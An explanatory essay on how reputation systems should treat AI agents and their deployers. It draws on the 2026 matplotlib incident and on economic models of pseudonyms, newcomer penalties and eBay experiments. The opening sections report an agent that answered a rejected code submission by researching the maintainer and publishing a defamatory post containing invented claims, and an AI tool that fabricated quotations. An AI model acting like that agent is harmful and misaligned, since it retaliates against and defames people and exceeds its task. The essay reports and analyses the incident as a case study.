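# Should AI agents inherit the online reputation of the people who deploy them?

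## Agents, principals and the three ways to assign a reputation

Reputation systems let strangers deal with one another online. A buyer checks a seller's ratings before paying, and the maintainer of a software project checks a contributor's past work. These systems were developed for people and firms, but AI agents now trade, review, post and contribute code as well. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions online with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation that deploys it and for whom it acts. A platform that admits agents must decide whose history to show beside an agent's name. It could show the principal's history, the agent's own, or a joint record for everything the principal runs.

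### The matplotlib dispute

A dispute over a small piece of code raised the question publicly in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, the target, described it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which people download about 130 million times a month. On 10 February, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*, an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a change to the project's code on GitHub that made it roughly 36% faster in benchmarks. The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an agent on a personal computer.

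Shambaugh closed the submission. Willison (2026), in a link post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, notes that the task was labelled "Good first issue". The project keeps some of these tasks for people who are new to open-source work. The project's policy also required any new code to have a human who could show that they understood the changes.

The agent replied "judge the code, not the coder" and linked to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The article, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates to 11 February, named Shambaugh and blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice. According to Shambaugh's first post, which the database reprints in full, the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked for personal information about him online, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted a second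 article and then an apology, and it kept submitting code to other projects.

Nobody knew whose agent it was, so Shambaugh asked whoever had deployed it to get in touch, anonymously if they liked. Six days after the attack, somebody published a statement without giving a name. The Shamblog's fourth post quotes it at length. The principal called the affair "a kind of social experiment", meant to find out whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the principal switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Supervision consisted of messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The principal denied having ordered the attack or having read it before it went up. When the agent reported the criticism, the principal told it to "act more professional" and left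 it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the principal's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Most of this is impossible to check from outside. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the principal directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence that the agent wrote it on its own is the activity log in The Shamblog's third post, which shows the account working day and night for 59 hours with no real break. The attack came eight hours in. But the principal could have sent messages at any point in those hours, and had good reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh asked the principal to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete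 the account, so that a public record would remain.

### What the record could and could not show

He wanted GitHub to preserve a reputation record, the history of past conduct, ratings or transactions that strangers see when they look up an identity. But the record is tied to an account name. If the principal has since restarted the same agent under another name, nobody looking at the new account could tell. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. There is no evidence that this happened here, though it would have taken very little effort. Shambaugh points out that an OpenClaw agent needs no registration, and that Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an X account, which could be unverified.

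A principal can also use several identities at the same time. Shambaugh reports in The Shamblog's second post that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Nothing suggests that the principal wrote any of them through other agents posing as unconnected bystanders, but if that had happened, the extra accounts would have been sybils. Sybils are multiple identities that one party secretly runs in a system that assumes they are independent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an online voting system as an example of a target. A company that openly runs forty support agents under its own name is not using sybils, because the definition requires secrecy.

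Both tricks work only if nobody can connect an account to the party behind it. Binding makes that connection by verifiably linking an agent, or one of its actions, to a principal. Chan and colleagues split it into two steps, first authenticating an identity and then linking that identity to the agent. They stress that the link need not be public. For example, an intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a purpose such as legal action, or a platform could learn only that some real person is responsible.

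Shambaugh improvised a crude version of this. He asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That would have proved that the person who sent the key controlled the account, but not who that person was. In the terms of Chan and colleagues, this is the second step without the first. More thorough methods differ in how much they reveal and to whom.

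### Informing strangers and punishing misconduct

"Without identity, who would we punish or know to ignore?" Shambaugh asks in his third post. A reputation system does both jobs. It lets strangers use past conduct to guess at future conduct and decide whom to deal with. It also punishes misconduct, because the owner of a bad record can lose business or trust later, and an owner who expects that has a reason to behave now.

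With people, a bad reputation usually both informs strangers and punishes bad behavior, but either can happen without the other. Anyone who reads the history of the crabby-rathbun account now knows to be careful with it, but the account's bad name hurts the principal only if the principal wanted to keep using it. A platform that quietly cuts a principal's privileges, on the other hand, punishes the principal without telling strangers anything.

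Both jobs got done in another case from the same affair. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the dispute in an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, its reporter apologised, and the editors' statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh counts this as the system working, since readers knew whom to be unhappy with and the publication had to win back their trust. An agent's principal can often start again under a new name, which a news site can't easily do, and how much a bad record deters depends heavily on how hard it is to get a new identity.

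### Why agents make an old problem harder

People have always been able to open second accounts, but someone who runs false accounts by hand has to write all the posts, which limits how many they can run. MJ Rathbun worked through three nights on a few words of guidance, and nothing in that arrangement would have stopped its principal from running fifty more agents like it. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that a misconfigured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens (the strings a program uses to log in) and 35,000 email addresses, or about 43 tokens per address. Tokens and addresses don't correspond exactly to agents and owners, so the ratio is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests one agent per person.

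Anyone who holds an agent's files can also copy it. MJ Rathbun's character and memory sat in text files on a virtual machine. Somebody who copied those files to another machine and connected the same models would have a second agent that behaved much like the first, under a name with no history. Which of the two should carry the record of the attack? This question does not arise for people. Chan and colleagues deal with part of it by distinguishing an agent from an agent instance. An instance is the model and its supporting software running for one user, with their own tools, memory and history of interactions. Two instances of the same model can behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment.

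Conversely, an agent can keep its name while its configuration changes. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory that together determine how the agent behaves. MJ Rathbun's model changed whenever its principal switched providers. Its instructions could change too, because they were in a personality file, SOUL.md, that ended by inviting the agent to update it as it went along. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The principal could not say when that line, or another about championing free speech, had been added. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the principal wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others.

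This matters especially for the informing job. If a maintainer had accepted ten good patches from crabby-rathbun in one week, they would have learned something about one configuration, but they might have been dealing with a different one the next week. People change too, but not overnight, whereas an agent can change whenever somebody edits a text file that configures it.

### Reputation, liability and permission

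Reputation is easy to confuse with legal liability and permission to act, which were also at issue in the dispute. Legal liability concerns who must answer in court and pay for harm. Chan and colleagues note that agents are not legal entities, so liability has to fall on some person or company, whatever record a platform displays. A principal whose agent has its own separate rating could still be sued for defamation. How courts will divide the responsibility is unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a summary of a closed workshop, describes concepts such as foreseeability and the "reasonable person" as likely to come under strain, and reports support for rules that fix in advance which party is responsible for what. Permission concerns what an agent is allowed to do. Matplotlib closed the submission because its rules did not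 let an unaccompanied agent take that task, and a spotless record would not have helped. The agent's demand to "judge the code" was really a complaint about permission. Chan and colleagues propose certificates that would state, among other things, how much autonomy an agent is authorized to exercise, and an agent with a bad record could hold a valid one.

### Three designs, and where the blame would have gone

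Under inherited reputation, the agent acts under its principal's record, and its conduct changes that record. Had GitHub insisted on this, the submission would have come from the principal's own account. The attack would have joined the principal's own work in that account's history, and a ban would have shut out both the person and the agent. The principal took care to avoid this. The blog post *Hit Agent* quotes the principal's statement, which describes giving the agent "several of its own accounts but none of mine". Others may have been less careful. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a man who alleges that Meta closed his accounts because it had detected his AI agent. If he is right about the reason, he lost his own accounts because he used an agent.

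Under separate reputation, each agent has its own identity and earns its own record. Blame for the attack would stay with crabby-rathbun, and the principal's personal account and any other agents would be unaffected. This is close to what happened in February, though it resulted from how the principal set up the agent, not from a decision by GitHub. The principal expected the damage to be similarly limited, and said in the statement that at worst maintainers can close the submission "and block the account".

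Under per-principal counting, all of a principal's agents share one allowance of votes, reviews or trust, no matter how many agents there are. Suppose MJ Rathbun had been one of five coding agents belonging to the same person, and GitHub allowed each principal a fixed number of open submissions. After the attack, GitHub could have lowered that person's limit, which would have restricted all five agents, including the four that had nothing to do with Shambaugh. If the five had joined a vote on whether Shambaugh had been fair, they would have shared one vote.

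Per-principal counting and inheritance both link an agent to its principal, but inheritance also shows strangers the principal's history. With per-principal counting, strangers may see five agents with five names and never learn who owns them, because the platform needs to know only that all five have the same principal.

None of the three designs requires the platform to settle the question Shambaugh gave odds on, which is whether the principal directed the attack or the agent produced it unprompted. The principal deserves more blame if they dictated every word, but each design puts the attack on the same record either way. The designs do differ in what the platform must know beforehand. Inheritance and per-principal counting work only if the platform can tell which principal an agent belongs to. Separate reputation works without that knowledge, so MJ Rathbun got its own record without anyone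 at GitHub having to choose the design.

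## Working out what a reputation can deter

The principal behind MJ Rathbun expected that, at worst, maintainers would block the agent's account. Opening another would have taken a few minutes, so the threat was weak. A bad record can't hurt its owner more than starting over with a new name and rebuilding a reputation would, which limits what a reputation can deter. Economists began studying this problem on auction sites and discussion forums in the 1990s. Most of their findings hold whether a person or a program uses the name.

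### Cooperation when names are free

The standard analysis is Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, a large community plays over many periods. In each period, players are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each can do better by cheating. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can see a name's full history, but nobody can see who is using the name.

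If names are permanent, a mild rule keeps everyone honest. Players cooperate with everybody, including newcomers, but cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous period. Breaking the rule gains a player 1 point now. With probability 1 − α, the player is still around in the next period and loses 2 points because the partner cheats instead of cooperating. Breaking the rule therefore brings no net gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which is true unless more than half the players leave every period. Everyone cooperates and gets the full point each time.

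This rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat under one name and return in the next period under another. This move, called whitewashing, goes unpunished because everyone cooperates with newcomers.

In theory the players could cooperate fully without mistreating newcomers if they all agreed to stop cooperating forever as soon as anybody cheated, because nobody would then dare to cheat. But one mistake would end cooperation for good, and Friedman and Resnick assume that each player has a small chance of doing the opposite of what they intended. Their example is a backgammon player who is losing when the network connection drops, which looks to the opponent like quitting. In a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so cooperation collapses almost immediately. A few players who enjoy making trouble would have the same effect. A milder rule, under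 which everyone resumes cooperating after a while, also fails because the next mistake comes too soon.

When an agent misbehaves without instructions, that can fairly be called a slip of this kind. Friedman and Resnick note that the community has to punish slips too, since otherwise people would cheat and call it an accident. The same reasoning applies to a principal who says the agent acted unprompted. That may well be true, but if a platform excused everyone who said it, principals who had told their agents to misbehave would soon say it too.

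### The newcomer penalty

Friedman and Resnick call the arrangement that survives mistakes "paying your dues". Veterans cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats. Nobody cooperates with a player who has broken these rules under their current name, so that player does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

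The dues only have to be high enough that a veteran gains nothing by cheating and coming back. Suppose veterans collect dues in a share q of all periods. A veteran who cheats out of turn gains 1 point. With probability 1 − α they are still in the game next period, now as a newcomer. If their partner is then a veteran, which has probability 1 − α, and it is a period when veterans collect, they lose 2 points. If the partner is another newcomer, which has probability α, they lose 1 point, because under the old name they would have been the one collecting. The expected loss is therefore (1 − α) × q × (2 − α), and setting it equal to the gain of 1 gives

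q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If a tenth of the players leave in each period, q is about 0.58, which means veterans cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings.

Each time this happens, the newcomer ends up 2 points worse off and the veteran 1 point better off, a net loss of 1 point. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). Compared with permanent names, the community loses about 0.5% of its payoffs if 1% of players leave each period, 5% if 10% leave, and 14% if 25% leave. Each player loses roughly half a point over a whole membership, which matters little where people stay for a long time. The loss per period will be larger among agents, since many principals will start an agent for one job and retire it afterwards.

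Friedman and Resnick then prove that in a large community with rare mistakes and turnover below 30%, no equilibrium does more than slightly better than the dues. An equilibrium is an arrangement from which no player can gain by departing alone. The proof has two main steps. First, veterans must on average do better than newcomers, by enough that nobody wants to cheat and return as a newcomer. Second, the way to create that gap with the least cheating is to have veterans cheat newcomers, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. Starting newcomers on small stakes and raising the stakes slowly wastes more.

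Charging dues only after a period in which somebody cheated helps in a small group but not in a large one. In a large group somebody has always just slipped, so one more cheat makes no visible difference to how the group treats the next period's newcomers.

Dues are one form of the newcomer penalty, the worse terms that an identity without a history must accept until it has earned trust. Honest newcomers face the penalty along with the whitewashers, because nobody can tell them apart. Friedman and Resnick found it in several places online. Sellers on eBay would wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, but ship to an established buyer at once. When two strangers traded Magic cards, the one without a reputation sent their card first. Software can also impose the penalty directly. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes a scoring system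 called Sporas, which starts newcomers at the lowest possible score so that nobody can raise their score by changing names. Prost also argues that two other common defences work only if identities are not free. These are limits on how much an account may do and scores that fall faster than they rise.

The penalty can be unpleasant for both members and newcomers. Friedman and Resnick quote a newspaper account of an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, where a girl who said she was 15 had deceived the members for months. Some parents stopped posting. Members agreed to let a coordinator check that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

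### Entry fees

Instead of mistreating newcomers, a community could charge money for each new name. If the players share out the fees, the community loses nothing overall. But Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee works for everyone, because a fee high enough to deter rich players can shut out poor ones. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each period, so that membership is worth at most 10 points, and each unit of the fee takes 1 point from a poor player but 0.01 points from a rich one. A rich player who cheats gains 1 point and has a 90% chance of needing a new name, so the fee must take about 1.1 points from them to deter cheating, which means charging about 111 units. A poor player wouldn't join at that fee, because they would lose about 111 points for a membership worth at most 10.

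Principals probably differ by at least as much. A fee large enough for a trading firm to notice is likely to shut out a hobbyist with one coding agent. Refundable deposits have somewhat different problems, which are better discussed with the other ways of limiting losses.

### Names that are free but cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick prefer a third remedy, once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one such identifier for each arena, such as an auction site or a family of support groups. The identifier is free and needn't reveal the person's real name. People can still use ordinary disposable names, but other players refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Choosing a disposable name would therefore signal a plan to cheat, so nobody chooses one. Everyone is then playing the game with permanent names, in which the mild rule works without dues for newcomers.

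The intermediary has to know who has already received an identifier, but a blind signature lets it do so without knowing which one. Friedman and Resnick explain this with carbon paper. A player types an identifier on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has never asked before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside. The player can then take out the signed sheet and show it to anyone.

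In the electronic version, the identifier is a new cryptographic key. The player disguises the key by multiplying it by a random number, the intermediary signs the disguised key, and the player removes the random number, leaving a valid signature on a key that the intermediary never saw. A careful player waits before using the key, because otherwise the intermediary could guess that the newest identifier in the arena belongs to the last person who applied.

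This scheme has weaknesses. Someone can collect several identifiers by borrowing other people's identities, although Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be reluctant to lend theirs. Each arena can have only one intermediary, unless competing intermediaries share their lists. Somebody must also decide how wide an arena is. In a wider arena, a bad reputation follows its owner into more activities, but observers can also connect activities that the owner would rather keep separate.

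A more basic problem with agents is that the scheme assumes each player already has one true identity for the intermediary to check requests against. People do, but a principal can copy an agent at will, and each copy would have as good a claim to an identifier as the original. The intermediary would therefore have to give identifiers to principals, and a platform that wanted to use them for agents would need a way to tie each agent to a principal's identifier.

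### Why a good name can be a temptation

In this game, a player with a spotless record can steal no more than any other player, but in real markets customers bring more business to a seller they trust, which gives that seller more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this effect in a model of a single service provider. The model is intended for agents that sell services over a blockchain, where anyone can create an identity without permission.

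Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the provider's record. The reputation level, F, is how well customers rate the provider. The maturity, M, is how much evidence supports the ratings, so five stars from three customers count for less than five stars from three thousand. Together they determine the volume, v, which is the amount of business customers entrust to the provider in one period. Volume grows with both F and M and is zero if either is zero. An increase in F raises volume more when M is higher.

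In each period the provider either serves its customers or robs them. If it serves them, it earns a fee f on every dollar of volume and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. The next period's score F is a weighted average of the current score and the latest rating, and a higher weight on the latest rating, λ, makes the past fade faster. If the provider robs its customers, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays a reset cost κ, and continues with a worse record. It values a dollar next period at β dollars now, where the discount factor β is less than 1. Gatta and colleagues call this provider the agent, though in practice the principal, who keeps the money, makes the calculation.

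They define the temptation to cheat as the value of cheating now minus the value of staying honest now. Leaving out the deposits that they add to the model, it is

(θ − f)v − κ + β × (value of the record after cheating) − (β × value of the record after honest work − cost of quality).

A better reputation raises v in this formula, so there is more to steal today, but it also raises the value of the record that honest work preserves. These effects are easiest to compare when records change so slowly that they are practically fixed. An extra dollar of volume is then worth f per period to an honest provider, or f/(1 − β) in total, while a cheat gains θ from it once. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more attractive if θ is larger than f/(1 − β), and less attractive if θ is smaller.

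Gatta and colleagues set the baseline fee at 6% and the share that can be stolen at 70%. With β at 0.9, the future fees on an extra dollar are worth 60 cents, less than the 70 cents a thief gets, so temptation grows with reputation. With β at 0.95, they are worth $1.20, so temptation falls as reputation grows. Solving the full model by computer, they find that this simple test works well when each period's news changes the record by a tenth of a percent. The test becomes unreliable as that figure rises toward 10% or 20%, where temptation can rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others.

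The provider may still not cheat as the temptation grows, because the cost of rebuilding may be too high. But the growing temptation means that a long clean record isn't proof of good incentives, though people often assume it is. Under the first set of numbers, the most trusted provider on the platform gains the most by cheating.

### Keeping a damaged name or starting again

A provider that cheats can lose far more business by starting again under a new name than by keeping its old one. Suppose it has a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.9, and each period's new information has a weight of one tenth. In the numerical runs by Gatta and colleagues, the volume of business is the square root of the product of score and maturity. If the provider cheats every customer and gets the worst possible rating for that period, its score under the old name drops to 0.81, its maturity barely moves, and it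 loses about 5% of its business. A new name in those runs starts at 0.01 on both scales, so the provider would lose about 99%.

Gatta and colleagues prove that, for given expectations about the future, a provider finds cheating at least as attractive when it keeps its old name as when it has to start over, as long as its old record is still better than a new one. In their computer solutions, forcing cheats to take a new name generally shrinks the range of situations in which cheating is the best choice.

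This can be reconciled with Friedman and Resnick, for whom new names were the whole problem, because the two models differ in who decides whether a cheat keeps the old name. Gatta and colleagues compare rules under which misconduct ends the old name with rules under which it doesn't. In the older model the player decides, and will choose whichever name is worth more. A platform therefore has to make theft count heavily against the old name and also start new names with a low reputation. If it does only the first, a cheat will switch to a new name, and if it does only the second, a cheat will keep the old one. An average that counts a theft as one bad rating among hundreds fails the first requirement, however hard the platform makes it to open an account.

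### A worked example

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 for its customers in each period (v = 1,000) and earns $100 in fees (f = 0.1). If it cheats, it can keep $800 (θ = 0.8). Its discount factor is 0.95 per period (β = 0.95). After cheating, it earns nothing for n periods while it rebuilds its name or a new one, and then recovers completely. It has no reset cost beyond those lost periods and spends nothing on quality.

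An honest agent earns $100 now, $100 next period, which is worth $95 today, and so on:

100 + 95 + 90.25 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.95) = 2,000.

A cheating agent gets $800 now and then nothing for n periods. When its fees resume they are again worth $2,000, but that moment is n + 1 periods away:

800 + 2,000 × 0.95^(n+1) = 800 + 1,900 × 0.95^n.

Honesty is more profitable if cheating is worth less than $2,000, so 0.95^n has to be below 1,200/1,900, or about 0.632. Cheating is worth $2,060 with n = 8, where 0.95^n is 0.663, and $1,997 with n = 9, where it is 0.630. Rebuilding must therefore take at least nine periods to deter cheating.

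In the calculation, the agent can cheat only once. An agent that cheats again after every recovery would earn 800/(1 − 0.95^(n+1)), which is far more when recovery is quick, but the break-even point is the same.

| Periods without earnings (n) | Honesty | Cheating once | Cheating after every recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $2,700 | $16,000 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $2,429 | $4,313 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $2,270 | $3,020 |
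| 8 | $2,000 | $2,060 | $2,164 |
| 9 | $2,000 | $1,997 | $1,994 |
| 12 | $2,000 | $1,827 | $1,644 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $1,481 | $1,213 |

Cheating brings in $700 more than honest work in the period when it happens, so to deter it, the later losses must be worth at least $700 today. Losing all income for nine periods is equivalent to losing $702.53 today, which is just enough. If customers gave new names half the usual income instead of none, the penalty would have to last 27 periods. If they gave them 90%, even a permanent penalty would be equivalent to losing only $190 today and would deter nobody in this position.

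The required rebuilding time depends heavily on the discount factor. It is 15 periods at 0.90 and eight at 0.99, and it never falls below seven, however close the factor is to 1. Below 0.875 no rebuilding time deters cheating, because all the future income from honest work is then worth less than $800, and the agent would cheat even if the platform could ban it forever. The test in *Tempting the Agent* gives the same threshold, with θ equal to f/(1 − β). A principal who plans to shut the agent down next week can't be deterred either, whatever interest rates are, because there is hardly any future income to lose.

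This deterrent also costs honest newcomers money. If every agent with a new name earns nothing for its first nine periods, an honest career is worth $1,260 at the start instead of $2,000, a loss of 37%. Friedman and Resnick's dues looked small by comparison because cheaters gained so little in their game. Here the agent can steal eight times what it earns in a period, so the penalty has to be larger.

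All of this assumes a party that weighs money now against money later. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh earned nobody anything, and it's hard to see how a longer probation for new accounts would have deterred it. A record of such misconduct is useful mainly as a warning to others.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

The best evidence on whether real customers treat new names harshly enough comes from eBay. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment with John Swanson, a co-author who deals in vintage postcards. Swanson's existing account had positive ratings from more than 2,000 buyers and one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings for the experiment.

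Swanson prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of the new names. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same information but different page layouts, so that buyers wouldn't notice the connection. Swanson handled the packaging, shipping and replies to questions in the same way under all eight names. Earlier studies had compared different sellers, and a seller with better ratings may also write better descriptions or stock better goods.

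Excluding two pairs with mismatched starting prices left 198. The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. It did better in 81 pairs and worse in 58. The other 59 were ties, mostly because neither lot sold. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay the established name 8.1% more, about $1.23 on a typical lot of $14.99.

This figure is rough. Its 95% interval runs from about −1% to 19%, and treating lots that sold at the minimum bid differently raises the estimate to about 19%. Some of the premium may also reflect buyers' own experience of Swanson rather than his public ratings. Buyers who had already left him feedback made up 24% of the bidders on his established name's lots, counted lot by lot, but only 11% on the new names' lots. It is also unclear how quickly a new name catches up. The new accounts collected between 5 and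 17 positive ratings over the twelve weeks, and Resnick and colleagues found no sign that this helped them.

A penalty of that size would not deter the agent in the example if the premium applied only to its fee. If customers pay an established name a fee 8.1% higher than they pay a new one, an agent that used to earn $100 a period earns about $92.50 under a new name. Even if that lasted forever, the loss would be worth $142 today, far short of the $700 needed to deter it. The higher estimate raises the loss to $310. But if the premium applies to the full $1,000, as it would for a dealer who buys goods for $900 and sells them for $1,000, the dealer loses $75 of the $100 margin under a new name, and 14 periods of that are enough. The same premium can therefore be a serious deterrent for someone with thin margins and almost none for someone who charges a fee for handling other people's money.

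Resnick and colleagues also don't know whether the premium is large enough to keep eBay's sellers honest. They suggest that the time and skill needed to become a seller may deter dishonest people, or that skilled, unscrupulous people can earn more elsewhere. An agent that can write listings and answer buyers weakens the first protection, because selling then takes less time and skill.

### After a first bad rating

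A second experiment by Resnick and colleagues tested the effect of negative ratings. They bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs of lots, listing one lot in each pair under an account with negative ratings and the other under a clean account. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and the negatively rated ones sold 14, though the negatively rated accounts got slightly higher prices. Neither difference was close to significant.

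With only 35 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The fake complaints were short and came from accounts with no history, and two appeared within a minute of each other, which Resnick and colleagues admit was a mistake. But they prefer the explanation that buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones beside each listing, and buyers had to click through to find out more. They cite the first version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004), which found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

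For established sellers, the first bad rating seems to matter much more than later ones. In the published version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed the feedback histories of eBay sellers. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. The ratings were not random, so some sellers may have been getting worse at the job, which would produce both complaints and falling sales.

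Taken at face value, a decline like that would be a strong deterrent. Suppose the agent in the example cheats, keeps its name, and then sees its income shrink by 8% every period forever. That income is worth $694 today. Adding the stolen $800 makes $1,494, well below the $2,000 it could have had by staying honest. But the agent would keep its old name only if a new one were worse. A new name that earns nothing for n periods and then recovers fully is worth 1,900 × 0.95^n, which is more than $694 whenever rebuilding takes 19 periods or fewer. If rebuilding takes eight periods or fewer, the agent is better off cheating and switching names, however badly customers would have treated the old one.

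Some eBay sellers may have made the same calculation. Cabral and Hortacsu find that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Sellers who exploit a good reputation before quitting would produce this pattern, but so would failing businesses that ship late. The model in the 2004 version allows for sellers who leave and return under another name. Feedback histories are tied to names, so they can't show how many of the sellers who left came back under new ones.

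## Letting the agent act under its principal's name

An eBay seller could abandon a damaged name, and an agent's name is usually even easier to abandon. Inherited reputation avoids this problem by having the agent act under a name that its principal already uses and wants to keep. If the agent cheats, the principal stands to lose other business as well. Unfortunately, this is true even if the principal did nothing wrong.

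### From a shared login to a labelled agent

In the simplest version, which needs no help from the platform, the principal logs in and the agent works inside the account. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, works this way, and Amazon sued over it. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the appeals court's opinion in the case, describes how it works. Comet runs on the user's computer, and the user can switch on an agent called the Assistant and ask it to find something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for its next step. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser, which is logged in to the user's Amazon account, with its saved addresses, payment details and orders.

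An agent that acts under its principal's name inherits the principal's whole reputation. If it makes a string of doubtful refund claims, they count against the customer as if the customer had made them. The platform and the strangers who read the record may not know that an agent is involved. Someone who checks a seller's 500 good ratings can't tell whether the seller or an agent earned them, or whether the same agent is still answering messages.

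An agent can also identify itself in the user-agent string, a short piece of text that tells each website what software a visitor is using. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way. Smith considers that choice central to the dispute, because the string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Developers will tend to hide their agents wherever disclosure gets them blocked, so a platform that wants agents labelled honestly has to let labelled agents do something useful.

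Once a platform can recognise agents, it can give each one a labelled page under the principal's account, collect ratings there and feed them into the principal's record. Suppose the principal has 200 ratings that average 4.9 stars and the agent has 20 that average 3.0. If the platform pools them, the average is 4.7, which would reassure a stranger about to deal with the agent and would barely hurt the principal. The platform can fix the first problem by showing the agent's own average as well. To fix the second, it has to count a theft by the agent as much more than one bad rating.

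### Credit passing down and blame passing up

Credit passes from principal to agent when strangers trust a new agent because of its principal's past conduct, and blame passes back when the agent's misconduct lowers the principal's standing. A platform can control the two separately by deciding how much business a new agent gets on its first day and how much of the principal's other income the agent's misconduct puts at risk.

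The agent in the worked example earns $100 a period in fees and can steal $800, and a dollar next period is worth 95 cents now. Suppose its principal also earns $200 a period from other work under the same name.

If the platform gives each agent its principal's full reputation but doesn't lower that reputation when the agent misbehaves, a dishonest principal can replace each disgraced agent with a new one that is fully trusted from the start. Stealing $800 in every period is worth $16,000, while the fees from honest work are worth $2,000. This is the worst combination, and a platform could end up with it by giving a badge to every agent of a verified customer while recording each agent's offences against that agent alone.

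The opposite combination, in which the principal takes the blame for its agents but they get no credit for its reputation, is safe but wasteful. Every honest new agent still has to serve a probation. With nine periods of probation, the principal loses about $740 for each new agent, and customers get little extra protection against theft, because the prospect of losing its own income already deters the principal.

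Platforms still have a good reason to give an agent less credit for its principal's good record than blame for a bad one. A principal's record is fair evidence of whether the agent will be honest, since the principal would keep the money from any theft. It is much weaker evidence that a new agent can do the job. A dealer who has described postcards accurately for ten years may deploy an agent that can't tell a reprint from an original. A platform could let that agent skip the probation that guards against theft and still mark it as untested.

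### Brands that cover several products

Firms face a similar choice when they launch a product, which they can sell under an existing brand or a new one. In *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (1988), Birger Wernerfelt treats the existing brand as a bond. Buyers can't judge the new product before they try it. If it carries the old name and disappoints them, they think less of the old product too, and the firm loses sales of both. A firm with a bad new product would rather not take that risk, so buyers can take the shared name as a sign that the new product is good. Unlike an advertising campaign, the bond costs the firm nothing if the product turns out well.

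If buyers treated each failure as an isolated accident, a firm with a bad product would use its old name too, and the name would no longer signal quality. Luís Cabral's *Stretching Firm and Brand Reputation* (2000) assumes that all of a firm's products share the same underlying quality, which gives buyers a reason to connect them. Agents often share an underlying quality too. If five agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a serious failure by one is strong evidence about the other four, but weaker evidence about work the principal does by hand.

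Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) deals with groups whose members each decide how to behave. Outsiders see a member's past imperfectly, so they also judge the member by the group's past behavior. A member who expects distrust anyway has less reason to behave well, which helps keep the group's reputation bad. New members can suffer for the misconduct of people who left long ago. Tirole also works out when a group's reputation can recover.

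A single principal who controls ten agents doesn't have the incentive problem of Tirole's members, because the same person collects the gains and suffers all the losses. A company may have that problem if ten employees each direct an agent under its name. In the worked example, the company loses business worth $703 when one employee's agent steals. If the ten employees share that loss equally, the one whose agent stole gains $700 and loses only about $70. The company therefore has to discipline its own staff, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

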